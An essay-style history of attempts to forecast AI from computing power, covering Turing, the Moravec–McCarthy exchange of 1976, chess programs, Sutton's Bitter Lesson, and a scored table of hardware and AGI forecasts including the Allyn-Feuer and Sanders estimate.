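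Turing doubted that computers had to become any faster. Parts of the machines of 1950 already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells, which he regarded as a margin of safety. He saw programming as the main problem and estimated the work involved. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people would write about 1.1 billion digits in fifty years, enough to fill the store, if they took no days off and threw nothing away. He concluded that "some more expeditious method seems desirable."

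Turing suggested programming something like a child's mind, which he hoped would need little built-in mechanism, and then teaching it. The experimenter would see how well one such machine learned, change the design and try again. He compared this to evolution but expected it to go faster, because an experimenter can trace the cause of a weakness and think of a change that would fix it. So Turing did use an estimate of the work involved to argue for an approach, and the approach eventually worked. But his estimate was of programmers' labour, which he put at 3,000 years, and he expected the hardware to be adequate either way.

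Turing's storage estimate has held up well. By Moravec's account, supercomputers had a billion bytes of memory in 1990, eight times Turing's figure, and home computers reached his figure, about 125 megabytes, by 2000. No program of that time could play the imitation game to his standard, so he was also right that memory would not be the main obstacle. Today's programs that can hold such a conversation are trained networks. One from 2022 contained far more knowledge than five minutes of chat requires, and it might compress to about 10 billion bits, ten times his figure.

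Turing was badly wrong about speed, at least for the kind of machine that succeeded. Suppose a network has 100 million adjustable numbers of ten bits each, which would just fill Turing's store. It needs about two operations per number to produce one word. The earliest electronic computers did a few thousand calculations per second, so a single word would have taken most of a day. Turing had compared the speed of one component with that of one nerve cell, but the brain's nerve cells all work at once, while a computer of 1950 did one thing at a time.

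### Moravec's case for raw power

In May 1976, McCarthy's student Hans Moravec argued in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* that AI researchers were using machines about a million times too weak, and that this was a major reason for their disappointing progress. The number of things a brain does at once was central to his argument.

Moravec began his argument with animals. Octopuses, birds and mammals developed intelligence largely independently, and the common ancestor of octopuses and mammals had only a primitive nerve net. He described a film in which an octopus, after many failures, pulls the cork from a fishbowl to get at a lobster. If intelligence had evolved several times by trial and error, he reasoned, it might be easier to build than people assumed.

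He compared the situation to the early history of flight. Birds, bats and insects had shown that flight was possible, but an aircraft with too little power for its weight is extremely hard to design. "With enough power anything will fly," he wrote, even a shingle, and engineers can work out the details of lift and turbulence once they have some bad aeroplanes to learn from. The actual history supports his argument less well. Samuel Langley's full-sized aircraft of 1903 had a 52-horsepower engine and fell into the Potomac River. Nine days later the Wright brothers flew with about 12 horsepower, because they had better propellers and a way to control the machine.

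The argument about AI itself was that researchers already knew brute-force solutions to most of its problems, but existing computers were too slow to run them. Researchers therefore spent their time looking for methods that needed less computation, even where they had no evidence that such methods existed. With more computing power, they could run the competing schemes and compare them. The first results would be clumsy, but researchers could use them to build better ones, and would arrive sooner at programs as efficient as any that theorists might have designed.

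Moravec got his factor of a million from vision. His basic unit was one simple operation, such as sharpening the edges, applied to a whole image of a million pixels. A carefully written program on a PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories, took 10 seconds to do this for an image of 256 by 256 pixels, so a million pixels would take 160 seconds. The visual cortex is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that performs one such operation, so he assumed that people apply a thousand operations to each image. They see about ten images per second. So:

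1,000 operations × 10 images per second × 160 seconds = 1.6 million

The human visual system therefore had the computing power of 1.6 million PDP-10s. Moravec reduced this estimate to about 100,000 because a program does not have to apply every operation to every part of the picture.

His second calculation used information theory. He assumed that the nervous system has 40 billion neurons, each able to switch on or off every thousandth of a second, giving 4 × 10¹³ bits per second. He rated the PDP-10 at 27 million bits per second at most, and at 8.5 million after allowing for the many sequences of instructions that lead to the same result. By these figures, the nervous system's rate is 1.5 to 4.7 million times the computer's.

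The two results agree less well than they seem to, because the first covers only vision and the second covers the whole nervous system. By 1998 Moravec put the shortfall at a factor of 100 million. The machine he asked for in 1976 would have had about 1 percent of the power he later thought necessary.

Moravec planned to link many small computers. An LSI-11 with extra memory cost about $1,000 in quantity and was somewhat less powerful than a PDP-10. A million of them would match a person for $1 billion, and he expected ten years of falling prices to reduce that to $1 million. Getting the computers to work together was the harder problem, and for that he adapted a sorting network designed by K. E. Batcher. Each computer labels its message with a destination and a priority, the network sorts the messages by destination, and each computer receives the most urgent message addressed to it. The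 network would need about four chips per computer in a system of a thousand computers and about 13 in a system of a million, so it would stay affordable.

In 1992 Moravec tried half a dozen ways of running a robot program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 small processors, but he never got more than about 40 MIPS from it, twice the speed of his desktop computer. Linking processors on a large scale eventually worked, and developers now train AI models on many thousands of connected chips.

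### McCarthy's slow test

John McCarthy replied before the end of the month in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He doubted that the extra power would be enough, or that it was necessary. He thought that a billion times the existing power, a thousand times more than Moravec wanted, might not produce human-level intelligence with the ideas of the day. He also thought that existing computers could reach human-level intelligence, and perhaps human-level vision, if people programmed them well enough. Both opinions follow from the view that AI lacked the necessary ideas.

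He also rejected the inference from animals, because engineers can reach some designs that evolution cannot. He called the claim that brute-force solutions were known "simply false".

To support this he used Moravec's own figures. If vision means applying a thousand operations to an image, and each takes 160 seconds on a PDP-10, the machine can fully process one picture in 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours. A newer model, the KL-10, would need 32,000 seconds, or about nine hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. If researchers lacked only speed, he should have been able to run the method slowly on one picture and show that it worked.

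This is a good test of whether anyone knows a method. A program that understands a picture after two days is useless for steering a robot, but it proves that the remaining problem is speed. Moravec had no such program. He knew roughly how many operations the visual system might perform, but nobody knew which operations to program. Under this test, his only excuse was limited memory, since a single million-pixel image would have nearly filled the memory of a PDP-10.

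But the test doesn't address Moravec's other argument, that researchers need computing power to find the method in the first place. Finding a method can take far more computation than running it. Carlsmith cites an image classifier that uses 10¹⁰ FLOP to label a picture but took 10¹⁹ to train. A PDP-10 ran at just under a million instructions per second. Even if each instruction had done the work of one FLOP, labelling a picture would have taken about three hours and the training about 300,000 years. So, memory aside, the finished classifier would have passed McCarthy's test in 1976, but nobody could have trained it on the computers of the time.

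McCarthy partly conceded this, writing that the shortest path to AI "may well include the million-fold increase in processing power" that Moravec proposed. For someone deciding what to fund, the shortest path may matter more than whether a clever enough programmer could have succeeded without the extra power.

McCarthy (2007) kept his general view in *WHAT IS ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE?*, where he wrote that the computers of thirty years earlier had been fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". He added that whenever a computer needs a lot of computation to do as well as people, its designers do not understand the mechanisms that would do the task efficiently. This claim is hard to refute, because every success by brute force then counts as further evidence of ignorance. Even if it is true, it could be poor advice, because researchers may find the efficient mechanism only after studying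 a wasteful one.

His other claim, that a billionfold increase might not suffice with the ideas of the time, looks right so far. A billion times the power of a PDP-10 is about 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly what one H100 performs, and nobody has reached human-level AI by running 1970s-style programs on such hardware.

### More computers or more researchers?

Moravec estimated that computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but that the power available to an individual AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS. The number of research groups grew, but their budgets did not keep up, so they bought cheaper machines. He thought lack of money was the major cause, and that a minor one was the belief, held by "McCarthy and others" and passed on to their students, that more power was unnecessary.

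The economist Robin Hanson asked in 1998 what this implied for funding. If progress depends on the computing power each researcher has, a funder could speed it up by dismissing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. Moravec replied with a small model in which 1,000 researchers each cost $100,000 a year and have a computer that costs the same. The price of computing halves every year, and the computers become powerful enough for human-level AI in year 20. If the funder dismisses seven-eighths of the researchers and spends the savings on computers, the remaining 125 have enough power in year 17. Ten researchers with supercomputers would have it in year 14.

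Moravec did not recommend this, because he thought ten people could not do enough trial and error in the time. He still considered computing power the "pacing factor", but he granted that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly got enormous machines. Hanson pointed out that the model was incomplete without a formula for how fast researchers make discoveries, given their number and their computers, but neither he nor Moravec had one. An estimate of the brain's computing power can help predict when a big enough machine will be affordable, but a funder dividing a budget between salaries and computers needs such a formula.

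Hanson also suspected a selection effect in Moravec's examples of progress that followed hardware, which were chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition. Many AI researchers had avoided those fields because computing power seemed to limit them. They worked instead on problems that seemed limited by the amount of knowledge a program contained, and faster computers might do little for those.

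### Chess

The argument can be checked against decades of computer chess. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) recounts that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, expected brute force to produce a weak player at best because chess has so many possible positions. But programs improved as their computers did. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, an expanded version of his essay, Moravec (1978) reported that a program had won the Minnesota Open in 1977 on a machine about 20 times as fast as earlier chess computers. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions per second when it beat Kasparov in 1997. Moravec credited forty years of progress to a handful of good ideas, stored openings and endings, careful tuning, and above all a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences the machines could explore.

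McCarthy thought AI researchers should use chess as geneticists use fruit flies, for research, but that the competitions had become something like fruit fly races. Deep Blue used vast computation to make up for lacking mechanisms that human players have, such as analysing parts of a position separately. McCarthy expected programs to play at human level with far less computing once researchers understood those mechanisms.

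Chess programs now need far less computing power than Deep Blue did, and with modern software IBM would not have needed a supercomputer to beat Kasparov in 1997. According to *Measuring hardware overhang*, the modern program Stockfish reaches Deep Blue's level on a 1994 personal computer with a 100-megahertz 486 processor. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* gives Stockfish 8 a rating of about 3,000 on an ordinary 1997 computer, while Kasparov's rating at the time was just over 2,800.

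This result also weakens the chess comparison Moravec used to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. A 486 completes at most one instruction per cycle, so that computer ran at no more than 100 MIPS, a millionth of his figure for the brain. If Stockfish were the standard, Kasparov's efficiency at chess would be one in a million instead of one in thirty.

The order of events still favours Moravec, because the wasteful program came first and the efficient one followed after much experiment. Stockfish's developers test changes by having versions of the program play thousands of games against each other on volunteers' computers, which are far faster than a 486. They also didn't achieve this efficiency by copying the human mechanisms McCarthy had in mind, since Stockfish still searches enormous numbers of positions.

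*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) estimates that hardware accounted for at least half of the improvement in each of five areas: chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. However, that share includes the changes in algorithms needed to use the extra power. Moravec could call those changes a benefit of faster computers and McCarthy could call them new ideas, so the estimate does little to settle their disagreement.

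### Speech, images and language

Moravec noticed in 1998 that faster computers had changed which approach worked best in other fields. At 1 MIPS, the best vision programs were hand-tuned for efficiency. At 100 MIPS, a program could evaluate many hypotheses with many adjustable parameters, and a learning procedure set those parameters better than an overworked programmer could. Programs that read printed text changed similarly. At 10 MIPS they relied on hand-made detectors for parts of letters, and after 100 MIPS they began to learn unusual typefaces from examples. Sphinx II, a speech recogniser from 1992, learned its word detectors from hundreds of hours of recordings by volunteers.

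Computing power has a legitimate role in choosing an approach to AI. Hand-written programs were a sensible choice for someone with a PDP-10 but became a poor one as computers improved. A comparison of approaches that is correct on today's hardware can be wrong by the end of a long project.

Modern image recognition resembles Moravec's 1976 sketch in that an image passes through many layers of simple local operations, but training determines what those operations are. McCarthy was right that nobody knew what to put in the layers. Training solved that problem, using computing power on a scale that neither man had discussed.

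In *Reflections on 2025*, Samuel Albanie (2025), a former computer vision researcher who now works on testing AI models, recalls spending months at Oxford designing specialised network structures for vision. In early 2021, a simple system beat them because its developers had used far more computing power for its initial training. He spent the afternoon walking around a park in shock.

Language is a harder case for McCarthy because it depends so much on knowledge. In 2007 he named common sense as the area in which AI was furthest from human level. He expected Turing's child machine to work eventually, but programs did not yet understand language well enough to learn much by reading. The leading language models have since learned mainly by reading, with large amounts of computing. This also weakens Hanson's distinction. A lack of knowledge did limit programs' use of language, but with enough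 computing a program could acquire that knowledge from text, without people entering it by hand.

### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from reward, gave the best-known statement of this pattern in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use computation have beaten methods built on human knowledge "by a large margin".

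He argues that researchers tend to plan as if their computing power will stay the same. Under that assumption, adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a program, and it does help at first. But over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, much more computing power becomes available. By then the built-in knowledge has made the program more complicated and less able to use the new power, and a simpler method overtakes it. The lesson is bitter because the researchers had preferred the approach that was overtaken and had put years into it.

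Besides chess, Sutton cites Go, where early researchers also tried to avoid search by using human knowledge. Go programs succeeded about twenty years after Deep Blue, when they combined large-scale search with learning from games against themselves. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In computer vision, researchers discarded hand-designed features such as edges and cylinders. Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that seem to keep improving however much computing they receive. He argues that the contents of minds are too complex to write down, so researchers should build only methods of discovery into their systems.

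A week later, the roboticist Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that people had merely moved their ingenuity elsewhere. Image-labelling networks are built to recognise an object wherever it appears in the picture. A network that had to learn this for itself would need many orders of magnitude more computing. People also design the rest of the network, choose the training procedure and label the examples. Brooks wanted to count the total cost of a solution, including electricity and human work.

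Brooks is right about the hidden human work, and Sutton's own essay mentions that modern vision networks build in this property. Researchers' ideas therefore still matter, but this is compatible with Sutton's main claim, since the ideas that lasted were ones that let a program make better use of computing. As one reader of Brooks's post pointed out, the knowledge that people build in should rule out wrong solutions without ruling out right ones, and it is not obvious how to do that.

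Brooks's predictions about cost have been less accurate. He called the growing expense of training unsustainable and warned that progress in chips was slowing drastically. Training did become too expensive for universities, as he said. But developers have kept paying for much larger training runs, and a dollar spent on AI chips still buys more computing power each year.

Other critics think people have applied the lesson too broadly. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) accepts that scale is necessary but rejects the slogan "Scale Is All You Need", which many readers took from Sutton. In *HOISTED/CROSSPOST* (2025), DeLong agrees that computing plus general methods "keeps winning" but asks which problems this combination can and cannot solve. Anirudh Goyal and Yoshua Bengio argue that a system needs suitable built-in assumptions to cope reliably with situations unlike its training data. *The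 Illusion of Replacement* (2026) complains that both sides have argued mostly by assertion and isolated examples: Sutton offers a history, and Goyal and Bengio list candidate assumptions without testing whether current systems already have them.

Sutton chose his historical cases after the results were known, which is a problem because some projects that relied on computing power failed. Włodzisław Duch, another of Moravec's commenters in 1998, mentioned Japan's Fifth Generation project, which advertised how many logical inferences per second its machines would perform and achieved little. Sutton could fairly answer that logical inference from hand-written rules is not one of his two methods. But then his lesson favours only approaches that improve with more computing, and researchers have to find out by experiment which ones do.

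### A brain's worth of computing

Sutton argues for choosing approaches that leverage computing power, so he doesn't need to estimate the brain's. He could be right whether human-level AI takes a thousandth of a brain's computing power or a million brains' worth. Moravec's 1976 essay also claims that human equivalence should come within reach at a specific amount of computing power, a million PDP-10s. Evidence that more computing power helps is easy to mistake for evidence that this amount is enough.

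Albanie treats the two men as advocates of one "Compute Theory of Everything", which had sat in a Stanford filing cabinet for fifty years. Of Moravec's statements, he relies most on one from 1998, that AI tends to improve at the pace at which researchers get faster hardware. He infers that AI is not approaching a plateau, because much larger computers are on the way. This inference uses only the trend, so it would be no stronger or weaker if Moravec's figure for the brain were wrong by a factor of a thousand.

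Estimates of the brain's computing power do seem to have been a poor guide to what the successful approach needed. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, Carlsmith's median for the brain, a computer would take about 16,000 years to perform the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP used to train Grok 4. Moravec partly foresaw this in 1998, when he expected manufacturers to train robots' programs on supercomputers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the machines inside the robots, and then copy the results. But even a machine with 1,000 times the brain's power would have needed 16 years to train Grok 4. For chess, the estimates were too high, since a program can beat the world champion with a millionth of the power that Moravec ascribed to the brain.

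The figure also would not have helped a funder in 1976 who accepted everything Moravec wrote. The largest scientific computers were about 100 times as fast as a PDP-10 and cost around $10 million, compared with half a million for a new PDP-10. Training Carlsmith's image classifier on one of these larger machines would still have taken about 3,000 years. The funder could have bought a hundredfold increase in speed and needed to know how well each approach would work with that increase. According to Moravec's later account, the best vision programs at 1 MIPS were hand-made, and trained ones did better at around 100 MIPS.

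## How accurate were the dated forecasts made before and around the biological anchors report?

A forecaster who starts from hardware makes three claims: how much computing power human-level AI needs, when that much computing power will fall to a stated price, and when the AI will arrive. Chip prices show whether the second claim is right. The first is harder to judge, because nobody has built a human-level machine and measured how much computing power it needs. The best available check is Carlsmith's range for the brain, 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

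The forecast date for human-level AI is hard to judge even now, because people disagree about what counts as human-level. Lee's *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026) compares three current forecasts. The *State of AI Report* predicts "AGI 2027" (artificial general intelligence) without defining it. The AI Futures Project forecasts an AI that can take over the coding at an AI company, which one of its authors expects in 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts and forecasters defines AGI as AI that outperforms top experts at 90 percent of non-physical tasks, for at most five times the human cost. The panel's median forecast is 2050. Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026) quotes experts who say that superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year. The table below treats human-level AI as not yet here, because no system can do nearly all human work.

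The earliest of these forecasts, in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), has no hardware figure. Good, a British statistician, thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, meaning one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Moravec gave several dates, including human equivalence within forty years in *Mind Children* (1988) and by 2050 in *Rise of the Robots* (1999). The inventor Ray Kurzweil has long predicted human-level AI for 2029 and still does, according to itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (2026). Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, set out a case for expecting superhuman AI by about 2033. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, gave a probability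 distribution on his blog in 2011. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, argued that the most demanding kind of AGI is very unlikely within twenty years.

| Forecast | Operations per second needed | Forecast for price or hardware | Result | Forecast for AI | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | None given | None given | – | Probably before 2001 | Wrong |
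| Moravec, 1974 | 10¹² | A few billion dollars by about 1984, with an Apollo-scale effort | Nobody tried | No separate date | – |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ | $10 million before 2010, $1,000 by 2030 | By 2004; 2017 for the chip alone | About 2028 | Open |
| Moravec, 1998–99 | 10¹⁴ | Supercomputer by about 2008, $1,000 in the 2020s | 2005; about $1,900 for chips in 2022 | By 2050 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | $1,000 by about 2019 | Wrong | 2029 | Open |
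| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10¹⁶ | Supercomputer by 2010, personal computer by 2020 | 2011; wrong | 2029 | Open |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ | Supercomputer in 2004–2008 for the low figure, 2015–2024 for the high one | 2005; 2018 | Possibly by 2033 | Open |
| Legg, 2011 | None given | None given | – | Most likely year 2025, mean 2028 | Open |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023 | 10²⁰ to 10²¹ for the brain | 16 percent chance of running costs under $25 an hour by 2043 | Open | Under 1 percent by 2043 | Open |

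The forecasters predicted hardware much more accurately than their reputation suggests, with Kurzweil's forecasts of consumer prices as the main exception. Almost none of their AI forecasts can be checked yet, because only Good's deadline has passed.

### Moravec's receding date

In 1974 Moravec thought the hardware was about ten years away, and thirty years later he thought it was 26 years away. Roughly three-quarters of the slip came from his conclusion that nobody would pay for a big machine, after which he cut the assumed budget from a few billion dollars to $1,000. If prices halve every 18 months, going from $3 billion to $1,000 takes between 21 and 22 halvings, or about 32 years. The other quarter came from his estimate of the brain's computing power, which rose from 10¹² to 10¹⁴ operations per second and so added ten years. Together the two changes move the date from 1984 to 2026,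 close to the "about 2030" that he ended up with.

By the end of the 1970s Moravec saw that there would be no Apollo project for AI. He then expected a powerful enough supercomputer in about 20 years, if people worked as hard on it as the weapons laboratories did. The hardware arrived on that schedule. The fastest computer of December 1997 performed 1.5 trillion operations per second, according to Bostrom, and the US government had ordered one twice as fast for its nuclear weapons programme, for $94 million. But AI researchers had no access to such machines, and by then Moravec wanted about a hundred times more computing power.

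His best-known forecast is one he did not quite make. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, wrote an imaginary dialogue in which Moravec announces in 1988 that *Mind Children* projects strong AI for about 2010. In the book, 2010 is a hardware date. If the trend continued, a $10 million supercomputer would reach 10 trillion operations per second before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer would reach it by 2030. The book puts human equivalence forty years away, in 2028. (In 2004 Moravec remembered the cheap machine as costing $10,000, with a date of 2020 or 2030.)

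Yudkowsky adds that Moravec "just about nailed" the supercomputer, which Yudkowsky says arrived in 2008, but it arrived several years earlier. The Department of Energy ordered an $85 million machine of that speed for 2000, and Virginia Tech's $6 million cluster matched that speed by 2004.

Yudkowsky's objection to the method still holds after these corrections. He argues that the arrival of AI depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Only the available computing power follows a smooth graph. His imaginary Moravec replies that even two tenfold errors in the same direction would shift the date by only seven years or so. If computing power doubles every year, that is right for the date when hardware becomes powerful enough. It doesn't defend a predicted date for AI, because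 a missing idea doesn't become easier to find every year.

The real Moravec seems to have allowed for some of this. In the late 1990s he expected suitable $1,000 computers in the 2020s, but robots that would start to rival human intelligence only by 2050. Treating his hardware date as his AI date moves his AI forecast more than twenty years earlier.

### What $1,000 buys

In *Faster than exponential growth in computing power*, Moravec (1998) plotted 150 computers built since 1900. The computing power that $1,000 could buy had once taken 20 years to grow a thousandfold, but by the 1990s it took about ten years, doubling roughly every year. His forecast required 100 million MIPS for $1,000, and personal computers had only just passed 100 MIPS.

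Nvidia's RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, went on sale in 2022 for $1,600. Nvidia rates it at about 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, so 10¹⁴ operations per second cost about $1,900. That price had to fall by about half by 2030 to meet his target. If $1,000 bought roughly 100 MIPS in 1997, computing power per dollar doubled about every 16 months from then to 2022. That was slower than the pace of the 1990s, but his forecast allowed for some slowdown.

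The score also depends on how one converts his units. With the formula Grace used, 100 million MIPS is only 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, and the RTX 4090 supplied that for under $600. By that measure he was too pessimistic. But he meant a general-purpose computer, and a graphics card reaches its rated speed only on programs that do the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. The price also leaves out the rest of the computer.

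His memory forecast was much less accurate. An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes, about one four-thousandth of the 100 terabytes he thought a brain needed. The $1,000 machine he described, with enough memory to match its speed, does not exist and will not by 2030 unless memory prices fall far below current levels.

*Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), the discussion in which Hanson asked about funding, contains two replies that would have moved the date in opposite directions. Anders Sandberg thought the retina was a poor guide to the cortex, which is more densely wired. He assumed 10⁸ groups of neurons with 10¹⁴ links between them, each carrying 100 spikes per second, and got 10¹⁰ MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure. The engineer Dan Clemmensen suggested that less than $6,000 of reprogrammable chips could give a desktop computer Deep Blue's power for chess and other tasks. If so, he wrote,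 the hardware for human-level AI was already available in 1998 and the rest was "merely" programming. Moravec's price forecast cannot show which of them was right about how much computing power is needed.

### Kurzweil's price and Bostrom's software

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second and expected a $1,000 computer to match it by about 2019. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he lowered the estimate to 10¹⁶ and expected supercomputers to reach it by 2010 and personal computers by 2020. He was nearly right about supercomputers, since Japan's K computer passed 10¹⁶ in 2011, but far off about personal computers. In 2022, reaching 10¹⁶ FLOP/s took 120 RTX 4090s, which cost about $190,000. The cards are about eight times faster in 8-bit arithmetic, which may be precise enough for a brain-like network, but enough of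 them to reach 10¹⁶ at that precision still cost about $24,000.

If prices halve every 1.7 years, as Epoch AI finds for AI chips, hardware that meets Kurzweil's lower requirement will cost $1,000 between 2031 and 2036. He had expected hardware to reach that price about a decade before human-level AI, to leave time for developing the software. If human-level AI arrives in 2029, as he expects, it will come before the $1,000 hardware.

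Kurzweil also expected the software to come from brains. According to J. Storrs Hall in Foresight Institute's *HEPP*, Kurzweil's estimates assume that engineers would have to simulate neurons and copy the circuit diagrams of real brains at a fairly low level. Hall treats this as a conservative baseline, with "every advance made the hard way". The leading AI systems of 2026 do not contain copies of brain circuits.

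Bostrom made the most careful hardware forecast of the group. He used Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations per second as his lower figure and 10¹⁷ as his upper one. Starting from the fastest computer of 1997, he calculated a range of dates for each, using doubling times of 12 and 18 months. IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ by October 2005, within his range of 2004 to 2008, and America's Summit passed 10¹⁷ in 2018, within his range of 2015 to 2024. He expected these machines to be the best experimental supercomputers in the world, and said leading AI laboratories might have to wait another ten years for the same power. They waited less than that for the upper figure. A hundred H100 chips can do 10¹⁷ operations per second at their peak, and developers were buying such chips by the thousand by 2023.

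His postscripts are useful because they show him checking his own forecasts. In 2000 he expected IBM to finish a machine capable of over 10¹⁵ operations per second around 2005, but his own figure for Blue Gene/L shows that this was too optimistic. In 2005 he reported that the Blue Brain project planned to simulate neurons in enough detail that a whole brain would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, 200 times his upper figure. In 2008 he explained that he had outlined "the case for" superintelligence by 2033 without meaning that it was likely, and he gave it less than a 50 percent chance.

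The paper's claims about software have held up poorly. Bostrom rightly dismissed hand-entered knowledge and expected progress from networks that learn. But he thought that backpropagation, the standard method for training them, worked only for networks of up to a few thousand neurons and would not scale well. He had more hope for learning rules closer to biology, and made "a wild guess" that neuroscience would supply the basic principles in about fifteen years, by 2012. A neural network did transform AI in 2012, by beating other methods at recognising images, but its designers had trained it with backpropagation, which the developers of today's leading models also use.

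### Smaller forecasts that have come due

Most of the dates forecast for AI have not yet passed, so the forecasters' intermediate predictions are the best available test of whether software follows hardware. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), Moravec described successive generations of robots. The first, which he thought might appear by 2010, would be as big as a person, have a "lizardlike" 5,000 MIPS, and be programmable for almost any simple chore. The second, with 100,000 MIPS, would learn from rewards and punishments. The third, with 5 million MIPS, would rehearse its actions in simulation.

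Computers became powerful enough earlier than Moravec forecast, but this did not produce the robots he predicted. Foresight Institute put a top-end personal computer of 2007 at around 100,000 MIPS, which was enough for his second generation of robots and twenty times what he had said the first generation needed. Yet nobody could buy a first-generation robot in 2010. Moravec was right that robot vacuum cleaners would be the first mass-market product, but they did not lead to a general household servant in the following decade.

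Hall had the same problem. In 2007 he averaged Moravec's two estimates on a logarithmic scale to get his own best guess at what AI needs, about 3 × 10¹³ operations per second, and expected that much computing power to cost $1,000 around 2020. Two years later, graphics cards offered about 2 trillion operations per second for $500. Hall had not expected this, and wrote that a hobbyist could now afford a machine of the required power, which would have taken about 16 cards and $8,000. His original forecast was still about right, since Nvidia sold a card of almost exactly the required speed for $700 in 2020. Hobbyists could afford that much computing power for more than a decade, but it did not lead to human-level AI.

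Legg's intermediate forecast is the hardest to score. In 2011 he expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years. OpenAI released GPT-2, which wrote fluent but unreliable text, in 2019, and the much more capable GPT-3 in 2020. Legg was right if GPT-2 counts as a proto-AGI, and at worst a year or so early if it doesn't.

### The case for less than 1 percent

Ari Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI with a doctorate in semiconductor physics. They entered their essay in a contest run by Open Philanthropy, which defined AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders set the limit at $25 an hour, including the cost of training and of any robot body, so an AI that could do everything but cost $1,000 an hour would not count.

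They divided the forecast into ten steps and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had succeeded:

| Step by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots | 60% |
| Enough chips and power | 46% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% |
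| No delay caused by AI | 90% |
| No derailment by war | 70% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% |
| No derailment by severe depression | 95% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiply ten probabilities and get 0.4 percent. They admit that this method is "almost fated to produce low odds", but defend it by saying that every step is necessary and that they made the later probabilities conditional on the earlier steps.

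The running-cost calculation starts from the common estimate that the brain performs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. It multiplies this by 1,000, because the network that Beniaguev and colleagues needed to imitate one neuron had about 1,000 units, and by another 100, because a neuron also computes when it does not fire and could fire about 100 times per second. The result is 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s. An H100 does about 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, and its assumed rent is $2.50 an hour. Matching one brain would therefore take between 100,000 and a million chips and cost between $250,000 and $2.5 million an hour.

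Electricity makes this worse. A million H100s, with their cooling and other equipment, draw about 1.4 gigawatts. A hundred million AIs, each running on a million H100s, would use about as much power as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders conclude that if AI becomes as cheap as people by 2043, it will almost certainly be because it needs far less computation than a brain. This seems to follow from their premises.

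They do allow for that possibility. They divide the requirement into ten categories, from 10¹⁶ FLOP/s or less up to 10²⁵ or more, and give each a 10 percent chance. They also give a 50 percent chance that chips become about ten times more cost-effective, 40 percent for a hundred times, and 8 percent for a thousand times or more. The combinations that cost less than $25 an hour add up to 16 percent. Including the several combinations that cost exactly $25 would raise that figure to about 25 percent, and the overall result to 0.6 percent.

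The choice of brain estimate matters more. If the ten categories were centred on 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, with everything else unchanged, the chance of cheap enough running costs would be about 66 percent, but the overall probability would still be only 1.6 percent. Even if running costs were certain to fall far enough, it would be 2.5 percent. Rejecting the paper's neuroscience completely therefore weakens its case only a little, because the low overall probability comes mostly from the other nine steps.

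Events have already tested some of the assumptions:

- They extrapolated improvement in chips of about 27 percent a year, or 38-fold in fifteen years. Epoch AI's figure since 2023 is 49 percent, which would give about 400-fold. Three years of a boom are weak evidence about fifteen, but at that rate the chance for the running-cost step rises to about 30 percent.
- Their rent of $2.50 for an H100 was meant to be optimistic, and it was. Buyers paid $2.74 in October 2026, three years later, and shortages have pushed up rents on old chips.
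- They doubted that AI could learn jobs without decades of trial and error in the real world, one attempt after another. Developers have largely avoided this for work done on a computer, by training on text and on many simulated tasks in parallel. For physical work the doubt is still reasonable.
- They cited driverless cars as a task that should have been far easier than AGI and had still had no effect on the market for taxi drivers. Waymo now sells driverless rides in several American cities, though that took it more than fifteen years.

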